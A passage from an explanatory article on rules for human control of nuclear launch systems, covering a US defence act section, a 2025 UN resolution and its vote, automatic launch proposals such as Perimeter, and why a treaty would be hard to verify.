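| Section 1638, US defence act for 2025 | Safeguards, including human action to carry out a launch | US law, but a statement of policy | No, though Congress can question officials and inspect programmes |
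| General Assembly resolution, December 2025 | Nuclear command systems as a whole | None, a recommendation | No |

The wording would matter if a state considered an automatic system like the one Lowther and McGiffin propose. A government could argue, as they do, that the president keeps control by switching the system on, and so claim that it complies with the Biden–Xi statement. Such a system would be harder to reconcile with section 1638, because in automatic mode nobody acts between the warning and the launch. Perimeter, which has duty officers, could comply with both texts if a person still has to launch the rockets.

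States that promise human control do not always support a common rule on it. In December 2025 the General Assembly called for human control and oversight of nuclear command systems, including those that use AI, by 118 votes to 9 with 44 abstentions. The United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea voted against. Three of them had already pledged human control in 2022, so they presumably did not object to human control of a launch. They may have disliked the resolution's scope, because it covers the entire command system and could include software that merely reroutes messages, or its premise that nuclear weapons should be totally eliminated.

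Verification would be difficult even if every nuclear power signed a treaty. Inspectors could watch an exercise in which officers have to turn keys before a missile is ready to fire. That would show that the launch procedure can include people, but it would not rule out a hidden program that can bypass them. States are also unlikely to let rivals examine the communications that carry their launch orders, since an enemy could use what it learned to block or forge an order.
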